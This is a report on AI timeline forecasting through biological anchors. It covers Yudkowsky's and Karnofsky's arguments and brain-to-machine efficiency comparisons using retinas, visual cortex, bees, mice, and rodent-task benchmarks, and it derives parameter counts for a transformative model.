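Shah and Shor disagree only about the size of a correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, thinks no correction would help. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue between him and a series of forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated from what he knew of the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

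Cotra's explanation for failures like this is that the forecasters left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thinks the more basic mistake is comparing brains and AI systems by how much computation they use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be informative. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing FLOP seems more sensible than comparing watts only because people know so little about how brains and future AI systems compute.

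He says the timing of AI depends on three factors: the computing power available, people's knowledge of how to build a mind, and the computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. The brain is a single data point on how much computing power evolution needed with its own very alien methods.

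Yudkowsky is nevertheless confident that a mind as capable as a human's could run on less computation than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, so anything a person perceives in a moment must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by running a huge number of neurons in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence and can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't in general imitate a long sequence. Some jobs that take a brain a great deal of computation should therefore take a chip very little. If this is right, efficiency ratios should vary enormously between tasks, as the ratio of 10¹⁵ for arithmetic suggests, and the ratio for matching pictures is a poor guide to the ratio for running a business.

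In the same dialogue, the imaginary Moravec suggests that evolution is stupid, so engineers with as much computation as a brain should do as well. Yudkowsky answers that by this logic the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. So Yudkowsky, like Shor, is willing to use a small animal as a test, at least of the claim that engineers can keep up with evolution. Image classifiers that match a bee with a similar amount of computation partly pass that test for vision, though they don't address agility.

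Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when spaceships will be invented. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, takes its size as his anchor, and sees that ships are getting longer. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and at one doubling every 18 years, ships would reach his figure for the moon's size, 350 kilometres, in 2052. He extrapolates ship length because he can measure it, but spaceflight depended on somebody working out how rockets work.

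### Karnofsky's reply

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out to him in Cotra's method, but still finds it useful. He reads her estimate as a soft upper limit on the date of transformative AI. She describes one expensive route, training a very large model by brute force. By the time somebody can afford that route, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. A new method that uses computation in a completely different way can then only bring the date forward, so the limit doesn't require future AI to resemble a brain or the networks of 2020.

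Cotra's argument holds only if the compute-heavy route to transformative AI works. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, because he suspected that a model with GPT's exact design, scaled up to Cotra's idea of human size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky replied in December 2021 that something not too far from GPT was a strong contender, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. Karnofsky was closer on this point. Models descended from GPT have since gone far beyond the level Yudkowsky had in mind, although their developers also changed how they train them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that most of the assumptions Cotra's critics challenged have held up, but that her central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Yudkowsky was right that this date was too late.

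Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents object that if the big-model route might not work at all, Cotra's date could be too early as easily as too late, so he can't also claim that her method predictably gives dates that are too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit. He replies that the biological estimate is very little evidence either way, and that he expects AI sooner for quite different reasons.

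Karnofsky answered the point about watts by listing conditions under which he would take a power-based forecast seriously. Among other things, AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, leaving aside waste. Its power use would have to come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's just as it began to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition. It would also have to show insect-like abilities at around the power an insect uses, and there would have to be no better measure. He thinks computation meets these conditions.

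This list also shows the flaw in the Victorian's forecast, since making a ship longer brings it no closer to space, whereas models with more computation had been doing more. The bee comparison directly tests the condition about insects. If classifiers had needed a million times more computation than a bee's brain to match pictures, Karnofsky would have lost one of his reasons for trusting the scale.

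Yudkowsky thinks a model sound enough to produce a year like 2050 should also produce bold near-term predictions that others can check. He says that a base rate is informative only when the two things being compared are similar enough, and he doesn't think evolution making a brain is similar enough to people making an AI. Another matched task would probably not change his mind unless somebody had used earlier matches to predict its ratio in advance.

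Chess offers some evidence on whether computation can stand in for knowledge. In a comment that Alexander quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compares Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. With modern algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 while spending about a fiftieth as much on computing power as the winner did. With modern hardware, it could have spent less than a thousandth as much. But old algorithms basically can't reach the playing strength of 2015 on any amount of hardware. The measured advantage of modern algorithms is therefore about 50-fold at the 1995 level of play and practically unlimited at the 2015 level.

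An efficiency ratio between a brain and a model may depend on the level of performance in the same way. Shor measured the ratio at the level of a bee that picks the right picture 60% of the time. The same type of network might stop improving well before it reached human-level work, as the 1995 chess program did, or a brain's methods might reach their limit first. A single measurement at the bottom of the scale isn't enough to tell which.

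A reader argued that data, rather than computation, might be the bottleneck, because nobody knew which training material would teach a model general skills or how to measure whether it had learned them. Karnofsky thought this objection was stronger than the ones Yudkowsky emphasised. The bee comparison can't answer it, because MetaOptNet had plenty of labelled photographs of roughly the right kind, and no equivalent collection exists for most of the work people do.

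### Why evolution didn't give bees general intelligence

Another argument about general ability starts from small brains but uses no benchmark task. If general intelligence needed little computation, a bee or a mouse could have evolved it, and an animal that could plan far ahead and solve new problems would presumably have left more offspring. No such bee or mouse has evolved, despite the very long time available, so general intelligence probably needs more computation than their brains perform. Some defenders of Cotra's framework have used this argument against the idea that a transformative model could be trained with only about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

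The argument assumes that general intelligence would have benefited a bee. There are several reasons to doubt this, including the bee's short life. A summer worker lives about six weeks, or 3.6 million seconds, while a person has lived about a billion seconds by age 32. A bee with a human ability to learn from experience would have nearly 300 times less experience to learn from than a 32-year-old. Mice live longer than bees, but most wild mice die within a year or so.

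A short life also makes learning less valuable. Zhang's bees took three days to learn the maze, a considerable part of the few weeks a worker spends foraging. An animal that inherits the right behaviour can use it immediately, and a bee can get much of the rest from a nestmate's dance. Queens provide only a partial test of how much lifespan matters. They can live for years with a brain of roughly the same size, but they spend nearly all that time laying eggs inside the hive, where they have little use for new skills.

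Diet is only an indirect objection, because the argument is about why a bee's brain isn't wired more cleverly at its current size, and better wiring need not use more fuel. Brains use a lot of fuel and a flying animal has to carry its brain around, which explains why bees don't have bigger ones. With brain size limited in this way, any neurons a bee devoted to long-range planning would have to be taken from vision, flight or navigation.

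The bee's body also limits the value of planning. A person who works out how to store water or trap an animal can build what they need, but a bee's legs and jaws are suited to flowers and wax, so most clever plans would be useless to it. Mice can handle objects a little better, but they are small enough that hiding is usually a better response to danger than inventing something.

Even if general intelligence would have been an advantage, evolution may have been unable to produce it. Natural selection only keeps changes that help immediately, so it can miss an efficient design if the intermediate stages are useless. It also has to build with neurons. If Yudkowsky is right about long sequences of steps, the most efficient design might require millions of them in a row, which a bee's brain can't perform but a chip can perform in a moment. The absence of such a design in nature would then be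 no evidence about what engineers can do.

These objections are weaker for chimpanzees, which live for decades, have hands and depend heavily on learned skills. Their brains are about a third the size of a human's. So the animals that would have gained most from general intelligence, and still didn't reach the human level, already had brains of nearly human size. This suggests that evolution's methods needed a brain close to human size, but leaves open how much less an engineer might need. Bees and mice provide little evidence, since they would probably lack general intelligence even if it required only a small brain.

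Learning from a few examples can't by itself show that a model is close to a human brain in general ability. Bees also learn from few distinct examples, with a brain about 100,000 times smaller than ours. This weakens the case some people made for expecting human-level AI sooner when language models began to learn new tasks from a few examples.

### What one match can rule out

The bee comparison is most useful as a check that could have failed. Before doing it, a forecaster might have worried that FLOPs in a neural network and FLOPs attributed to a brain were unrelated, so that a network would need a billion times more computation than an animal for the same task, or a billion times less. Shor thought a much larger gap than the one she found would have made extrapolation from brains much more suspect. Her ratio, the recounts, and the corrections for generality and partial use nearly all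 put the central estimate between about 0.06 and 1,000, which is a wide range but a small part of what was conceivable.

The choice of task makes the match less impressive. Shor wanted a task that bees and existing models could both do respectably. This excludes arithmetic, where the ratio is astronomical, and anything a bee could do in 2021 that no model could, since no ratio can be calculated. Both kinds of task are also evidence of how brains compare with machines. The check therefore covers only insect-level visual recognition. To trust the scale further up, a forecaster needs ratios from other skills and larger brains. If those ratios were millions of times larger or smaller, the agreement on bees would look like luck.

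## Other tasks and animals used for the same comparison

Picture sorting is one of several tasks on which forecasters have compared brains with machines. Some take a small piece of the brain whose job engineers can imitate, and others set a whole animal against a whole program. With a piece of the brain the arithmetic is simpler, because nobody has to estimate how much computation the tissue performs:

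required FLOP/s = FLOP/s of a program that does the tissue's job × (size of the human brain ÷ size of the tissue)

Joe Carlsmith, in his summary for Open Philanthropy, calls this the functional method. If the researcher estimates brain and tissue in the same way, the tissue's FLOP count cancels out, and the method gives the same answer as dividing the brain's FLOP/s by an efficiency ratio. The researcher must also assume that the program does everything the tissue does, and that the rest of the brain works much like the tissue.

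### The retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibres. Moravec chose it because biologists understood it better than most of the brain, and because robots already needed programs that did something similar.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, takes each fibre to report differences in light, over space or time, at one patch of the image. The nerve then carries a million edge and motion detections per image, and he estimates that the retina processes ten images per second. Robot-vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions per detection:

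1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he concluded that 10¹⁴ instructions per second would match the brain. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, although an instruction, which is a single step of a program, is only roughly comparable to a FLOP.

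The result depends heavily on how the brain's size is compared with the retina's. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he scaled by number of neurons in the 1980s and got 10¹³. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in his 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10¹². A forecaster could also scale by mass, synapses or energy use. According to Carlsmith, the options give factors from 10³ to 10⁶, so Moravec's estimate for the retina implies between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain.

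At 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain, each neuron accounts for only about 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate the combined behavior of groups of about a thousand neurons. Such programs are enough for a forecaster's purposes, but nobody knew how to write them for most of the brain.

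Moravec also saw some agreement between his estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and its memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, it holds 10¹⁴ bytes, or one byte for each instruction per second, which is about the proportion found in ordinary computers. But he points out that computers have this proportion because they work at a human pace, and that faster or slower machines depart from it. The match therefore only weakly supports his estimate.

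A more serious problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells capture more of these functions. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. He is very unsure of these numbers because they depend on image size and on how the networks would scale to a million output cells, and because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

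Moravec's edge detectors and the neural networks differ by a factor of at least 10,000 in the compute they use for the same piece of tissue. If each retinal neuron takes 10⁴ FLOP/s to simulate, the value Shor used for bees, the retina runs at about 10¹² FLOP/s. The edge detectors would then be 1,000 times more efficient than the retina, and the neural networks 10 to 100 times less efficient. The true ratio may lie between these figures, since the edge detectors do too little of the retina's work and the networks probably use more compute than that work requires.

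Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain would be doubtful even if a program imitated the retina perfectly. The retina changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does, is more specialised, and works within unusual physical limits. Scaling up from it assumes that tissue which learns and plans takes about as much computation per gram to imitate as tissue which filters images.

### The visual cortex

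The visual cortex handles later stages of vision, including recognition, so it is somewhat closer to the abilities that matter for transformative work. Engineers also had a plausible substitute for it by 2020. Image classifiers could sort colour photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, and their internal features somewhat resembled those that neurons in the visual cortex detect.

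Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that speed would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex only classified images, and the classifier did this as well as a person, scaling by neuron count would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain.

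Carlsmith accepts neither condition. The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so he guesses what share of it works on something like classification. His most cautious guess is 1% of the primary visual cortex (V1). V1 is the large, well-studied area where visual signals first arrive, and it has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. Classifiers are also worse than people at recognising things. Slight changes to a picture can fool them, they usually work with smaller images than the cortex receives, and people can recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing. He therefore multiplies the classifier's computation by 10, 100 or 1,000 to estimate what a fully human-level classifier would need.

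| Estimate | Cortex at work on the task | Share of the whole brain | Allowance for weaker classifiers | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In the middle row, a human-level classifier needs 10¹² FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.01% gives 10¹⁶. The agreement with Carlsmith's main estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which he built up from neurons and synapses, is weaker evidence than it seems. The two adjustments raise the result by a factor of between 100 and about 300,000, and he calls his values for them "very made-up". Even the visual cortex's share of the brain, which is measured, depends on whether it is calculated by neuron count or by volume. The cerebellum has about 80% of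 the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its volume, so the visual cortex's share is larger by volume, and scaling by volume would lower every row.

He concludes only that his main range is probably not much too low. An estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would require that a classifier running ten times per second does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of V1, which is possible but a strong assumption.

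Gunnar Zarncke made a similar estimate by comparing a much larger classifier, CoAtNet-7, with V1 alone. CoAtNet-7 has 2.5 billion parameters and takes 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image, or 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at ten images per second. V1 has about 0.3% of the brain's neurons and 1% of its volume. Scaling up to the whole brain gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by neuron count and 3 × 10¹⁵ by volume. He also scaled up the 2 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the classifier, which gave less than 10²⁶ FLOP for a whole brain. He noted that this was low compared with Cotra's training estimates.

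Zarncke came to distrust the result before he posted it. He had chosen V1 because he wanted a brain region whose full function a program could already perform, but then realised that V1 does much more than recognise still images of 512×512 pixels. Programs were still far from human performance at its other tasks. He tried hearing instead, but the figures were harder to find, and speech recognition had not reached human level either, for example when several people talk at once. Carlsmith would make an allowance for the abilities programs lacked, whereas Zarncke thought these gaps undermined his own starting assumption.

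The two estimates also show how much the result depends on the choice of classifier. CoAtNet-7 uses about 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. It is more accurate, but both are roughly as good as a person by some reasonable standard, so "human-level image recognition" required anywhere from 10⁹ to more than 10¹² FLOP per image. The comparison of bees with MetaOptNet and a smaller network had the same problem to a lesser degree.

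### Whole animals

A forecaster who compares entire animals with entire programs doesn't have to guess how much of a brain works on a task, but there may be no shared task on which to compare them. For example, Cotra judged that the StarCraft program AlphaStar matched a bee in both sophistication and computation, and that GPT-3 was more sophisticated than either. This ranking is at least consistent with their sizes. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and does about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so at a human reading pace it uses somewhat over 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, roughly a hundred times Shor's figure for a bee.

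But it's hard to say what would count as getting the order wrong. AlphaStar beats nearly everyone at StarCraft II and a bee can land on a moving flower, but neither can do the other's task. Any score has to weigh these abilities against each other, and there is no natural unit for doing so. One forecaster noted that opponents could trick AlphaStar into repeating the same stupid mistake, which made it look more like a collection of rules of thumb than a planner, and added that insects have this weakness too. That is a fair observation, but it doesn't measure how AlphaStar's abilities compare with an insect's, and someone who expected AlphaStar to resemble a mouse could have found similarities to mice.

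Cotra's expectations may also have influenced her judgments, because she knew roughly how much computation each system used before she judged how impressive it was. In a stricter test, biologists and game players would rank a mixed list of animals and programs without knowing their sizes. Even then, a ranking gives only an order. An efficiency ratio requires equal performance, and people can't reliably judge whether an animal and a program perform equally well or whether one is ten times better.

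Cotra compared models with animals by the computation each needs to run. Jacob Cannell instead compares them by the total computation each has spent on learning, arguing that a system's abilities depend on how much it has learned as well as on its size.

The change of measure greatly alters the comparison. At Shor's figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a bee that lives six weeks performs about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in its life. AlphaStar's training took 10²³ FLOP, which is as much as two million bee lifetimes and about a tenth of what a human brain performs by age 32. AlphaStar is therefore similar to a bee in the computation it needs to run, but not far below a person in the computation used to train it. Almost nobody would say that AlphaStar had a tenth of a person's general ability, so total learning seems a poor measure, at least for a model that learned only one game.

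One possible defence is that a lifetime count leaves out what animals inherit. Including the computation from evolution would raise the animals' totals, but nobody knows how much of the computation in ancestral brains to attribute to one bee.

A sceptical reader of Cannell's comparison wanted the claim of animal-level AI tested before relying on it. The reader was 80% confident that a network trained to match a cat's or raven's vision would not do better than the animal if the test allowed for the animal's flexibility. A reply defending Cannell's view was that networks already matched the human visual cortex at recognising images, and that language models matched the brain's language areas in most respects. Zarncke was troubled by the same disagreement over whether recognising images is what the visual cortex does or only a small part of it. The reply added that a faithful model of a bee's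 brain might well arrive after human-level AI, because nobody would pay for one. If so, the absence of a convincing artificial bee is poor evidence that models are still below the level of bees.

### Eyes, kidneys and solar panels

Cotra set her model at ten times the size of the brain partly by looking at devices unrelated to thinking. *Paul Christiano*, an archive page that reproduces Scott Alexander's account of her report, describes how she combined her comparison of AlphaStar and the bee with Christiano's survey of human inventions and their evolved counterparts. He usually measured the energy or mass a device needs for a given level of performance. By this measure, human designs were typically 100 to 1,000 times worse, and they cost another 100 to 10,000 times more to make.

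Christiano made rough estimates for the kidney and the eye. A dialysis machine draws 2 or 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or about 170 watts on average. He guessed that a kidney uses about half a watt, so the machine uses several hundred times as much power. He compared the eye with a 2003 camera sensor, which needed about ten times as much power and had a tenth of the resolution in time and a hundredth of the precision. Multiplying these factors gives a gap of 10,000, but he thought that was too generous to the eye, and his best guess was about 1,000.

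How solar panels compare with leaves depends heavily on the measure. Panels convert sunlight into energy slightly more efficiently. But at the prices Christiano used, a panel took about 4,000 days to generate as much energy as its cost would buy. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, which makes the panel about 8,000 times worse by this measure.

His entry for computer chips is the most relevant but the least independent. He put the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts and the V100 chip at 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on 300 watts, a gap of about 300, which he reduced to between 10 and 100 because the chip moves more data per operation and works at higher precision. This comparison assumes an estimate of the brain's computation, so it can't also support that estimate. It also concerns energy per FLOP, whereas Cotra needed to know how many FLOP a model requires for a task. A chip could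 use a lot of energy per operation while running a program that needs few operations.

The gap was also changing fast. Christiano estimated that an ordinary processor from 2000 performed about a thousand times worse per watt than the V100. If engineers close the gap at different speeds in different fields, a typical gap for hearts and cameras in 2020 is weak evidence of the gap for neural networks in any given year.

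Critics object mainly to the size of the sample. The survey covers seven kinds of device, and Christiano wanted a more representative list, though he admitted that it's hard to say what "representative" would mean here. One critic called the argument crazy but said it would be convincing with a rule for choosing measures in advance, more devices, and a repeat of the exercise for 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap is similar across fields at each date. The critic thought the gap could be similar if evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, because it might then mostly reflect how thoroughly each has searched, whatever they are designing. The critic also asked why anyone should compare brain size with model size rather than compare the computation that went into training each.

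AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a project that would have supplied the larger sample. The group listed 32 problems with both evolved and engineered solutions, from hovering to adhesion, and planned to record how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's performance to twice it. The project page reports no overall results, but some of the data exist, including AI Impacts' figures for early aircraft. The Wright Flyer moved 0.02 to 0.06 kilograms one metre per joule, and the later Model B moved 0.036 to 0.12, so efficiency roughly doubled in the first few years of powered flight. Because the gap between engineered and evolved performance can change this quickly just after an invention appears, it would be a poor guide to a field as young as deep learning.

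The comparison comes out differently for language than for Christiano's devices. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) compares human conversation, at 100 to 300 words per minute, with language models running on ordinary graphics chips, and finds that the models process language about as efficiently as people or more so. However, a model only had to score as well as GPT-2 to be included, and GPT-2, released in 2019, was far worse than a person at nearly everything people use language for.

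### Mice and models on the same tasks

Since 2025, researchers have begun to test animals and models on tasks designed for both, which removes some of the guesswork from comparing them. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which mice and programs look for the same object in the same virtual landscape of trees, grass and moving shadows. A thirsty mouse with its head held still runs on a floating ball in front of three screens. A grey object appears somewhere ahead, up to about 80 centimetres away, and the mouse gets a drop of water if it reaches the object within five seconds. A program controls the same movements and sees a greyscale image of 86×155 pixels, which is somewhat sharper than a mouse's vision.

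The *Mouse vs AI* competition compares how well mice and AI programs cope when the view gets worse. Entrants could train their programs in clear conditions and in fog, and the organisers then tested them on three further kinds of disturbance that they had kept secret. The score is the average of the mean success rate and the success rate in the worst condition. The mice took about 13 sessions to learn the task, after which they routinely succeeded more than 70% of the time. According to the competition's website, their success dropped only modestly when the view deteriorated. The organisers' baseline programs often failed under the same conditions.

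The entrants soon did much better than the baselines. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, won with a network of only two convolutional layers and 1.4 million parameters. It averaged 96.8% and reached 94% in its worst condition, for a score of 95.4%. Larger networks did worse. One with 24 layers averaged 81% and fell to 51% in its worst condition because it had overfitted to its training views.

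The network's description gives enough detail to estimate its compute. If it adds no padding around the image, the first layer applies 1,024 weights at 740 positions and the second applies 8,192 weights at 153 positions. The remaining layers use about 1.45 million weights once each, for a total of 3.5 million multiply-adds, or 7 × 10⁶ FLOP per image. At ten images per second, the network runs at 7 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so at 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron, its brain runs at about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s before counting synapses. The efficiency ratio is therefore about 10,000. If the network had to process every frame the mice saw, at 45 per second, the ratio would be about 2,000.

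Dividing the human brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by these ratios would give an estimate of 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for a transformative model, which is smaller than GPT-3. This is not credible, since GPT-3 did not transform the economy. The task is probably too easy, because finding a grey object in five seconds needs little of a brain that also lets the mouse raise young, avoid owls and remember where food is. The mouse also has to learn to steer a ball with its feet and loses interest as it becomes less thirsty, so 70% may understate what it can see.

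A second contest on the same data tested how well each network's internal activity, when it was shown the mice's recorded view, predicted the firing of neurons in their visual cortex. The organisers first reduced every network's activity to the same number of dimensions, so that a larger network couldn't win just by supplying more numbers to predict from. Pham and colleagues won this contest too, but with a network of 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million parameters, about 13 times the size of the network that found the object best. The difference hints at how much the smaller network leaves out, and it fits Rohin Shah's objection to the bee comparison, that an animal's visual system does a good deal of work that the benchmark doesn't test.

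*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tests a broader set of abilities. It turns nine classic rodent experiments, including mazes, lever tasks and shock avoidance, into small maps made of text characters, and tests 13 language models on them. The instructions were the same for every task and didn't mention the goal, so the models had to work out what to do from rewards. Random moves succeeded 38% of the time and the best open-weight model 68%. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 86.7%, compared with 78.9% for rodents.

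The largest change was in an eight-arm maze with food in four of the arms, where an animal has to remember which arms it has visited. Rodents succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 10% for the best open-weight model and 100% for Opus 4.7. Size alone doesn't explain such differences, since within one family of open-weight models the 7-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 72-billion-parameter one. Bugaud suspects that the later stages of training matter more than parameter count. If so, forecasts based only on model size will miss much of what determines whether a model can match a mouse.

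The percentages make the models' lead over rodents look more secure than it is. No rodent took these tests, so Bugaud calculated the rodent score of 78.9% from published learning curves, which came from different procedures with different measures of success. He also gave each model every maze in three formats and kept its best result. With ten trials per format, a model with a true success rate of 80% in every format would score about 90% on average. Some tasks also lose their difficulty when written as text. In the Morris water maze, a rodent has to find a platform hidden under the water, but the text map marks the platform with a symbol, and a simple search program that reads the map succeeds every time.

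This benchmark doesn't give an efficiency ratio, because developers don't publish the sizes of the strongest models. The other comparisons give numbers, although several of those below are scaled from the stated inputs.

| What the researcher compares | Brain estimate or efficiency ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retina and edge detection | Brain of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second | The programs do only part of the retina's job |
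| Retina and networks that predict its firing | Brain of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s | The networks may waste most of their computation |
| Visual cortex and EfficientNet-B2 | Brain of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Two guesses supply most of the result |
| V1 and CoAtNet-7 | Brain of 3 × 10¹⁵ to 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | V1 does much more than recognise still pictures |
| Bee and AlphaStar, by computation to run | Ratio of about 1 | They share no task, so there is no score |
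| Bee and AlphaStar, by computation spent on learning | AlphaStar used about 2 million bee lifetimes | Leaves out what the bee inherits |
| Evolved organs and human devices | Devices 100 to 1,000 times worse in energy use | Seven kinds of device, and energy is not FLOP |
| Mouse and a two-layer network, finding an object | Ratio of about 2,000 to 10,000 | The task needs very little of a mouse's brain |
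| Rodents and language models in text mazes | None | Unknown model sizes, and no rodent took the test |

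## From the comparison to a parameter count and a date

Dividing the human brain's FLOP/s by an efficiency ratio gives the size of a transformative model. A forecaster also needs a parameter count and a training cost to estimate a date. Cotra worked through these steps for a model ten times the size of the brain, equivalent to an efficiency ratio of 0.1. The same steps work for the efficiency ratios derived from bees.

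### From 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters

Cotra starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. In the interview with Filan, she said she subtracts one order of magnitude for the model's narrower abilities and adds about two because human engineers' designs are weaker, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. If she had thought the networks of 2020 were as well designed as brains, her estimate would have been 10¹⁴.

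To turn this into a parameter count, Cotra estimates how many FLOP a network performs per parameter per second. In typical designs, the figure is about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each forward pass. She thought 0.1 to 10 passes per second would be enough, for three reasons:

- Each synapse in the human brain receives a spike about 0.1 to 2 times per second. If parameters do roughly the job of synapses, a model should use each one about that often.
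- People speak about 2.5 words per second, read about 4 and type slightly more than 1. A model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes per second to keep up.
- People take about 250 milliseconds to react, and fighter pilots and the best video-game players take closer to 100. If each pass produces one action, matching them takes 4 to 10 passes per second.

These reasons are only partly consistent, since the synapse argument supports a slower rate than reaction times do. The range also applies only to a model working at a human pace. Cotra expected training with a long horizon to need thousands of passes per second, because a model that gets feedback once per subjective year would otherwise take far too long to train.

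Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters, with a midpoint of 10¹⁵ on a logarithmic scale. But Cotra expected developers to aim for more computation per parameter, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data. She therefore divided 10¹⁶ by about 30 (10^1.5) instead of 10, which gives a median of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

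For a plain language model, 30 FLOP per parameter per second is probably too high. Such a model does about 2 FLOP per parameter per pass, so four passes per second would make the figure about 8, which implies about 10¹⁵ parameters. Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* uses 10 FLOP per parameter and gets about the same number.

Image networks differ in the other direction, with more FLOP per parameter. MetaOptNet's ResNet-12 does about 84 FLOP per parameter on each image, close to the top of Cotra's range, and the four-layer network that matched the bees does about 250. Cotra left out ratios above 100 because they mostly come from pure image models, which she thought were less representative of a transformative model.

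A forecaster should therefore compare the bee with the classifiers in FLOP/s first, then convert to parameters. Comparing the bee's billion synapses directly with the classifiers' weights gives ratios of about 80 for MetaOptNet and 9,000 for the four-layer network, whereas comparing computation gives 20 and 700.

### How to read the estimate

The figure of 3 × 10¹⁴ is the middle of a wide distribution. Cotra shifted her whole distribution for model size down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the parameter count is at least as uncertain as the brain estimate and the tenfold adjustment behind it. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that introduced the report, she called her numbers "very much in flux".

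This parameter count isn't the minimum a transformative model could have, because Carlsmith's figure for the brain, in the report published by Coefficient Giving, isn't a minimum either.

The estimate also assumes 2020 methods. Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the computation needed in later years, possibly to less than was used to train AlphaStar. A transformative model built in 2035 with a hundredth of the parameters she estimated therefore wouldn't show that her estimate for 2020 was wrong.

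The parameter count also shouldn't be treated as a design target, because a developer can train a smaller model for longer, or use a mixture of experts to get far more parameters for the same computation. For example, a network that uses 5% of its parameters on each input does about 0.1 FLOP per parameter per pass, a tenth of the bottom of Cotra's range. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and one pass per second, it would have 10¹⁷ parameters.

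### The same steps with other ratios

For any other efficiency ratio, the calculation is

parameters = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ efficiency ratio ÷ 30

The calculations in the table are this report's own and use ratios from the recounts and corrections of the bee comparison. The last column replaces the factor of 30 with Cotra's full range of 0.1 to 1,000.

| Efficiency ratio | Where it comes from | Model FLOP/s | Parameters | Range |
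|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Shor's estimate | 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ to 10¹³ |
| 20 | MetaOptNet recounted, one image; also Shah's guess | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | MetaOptNet recounted, five images | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹¹ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.4 | One-image recount with Shah's correction | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹² to 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
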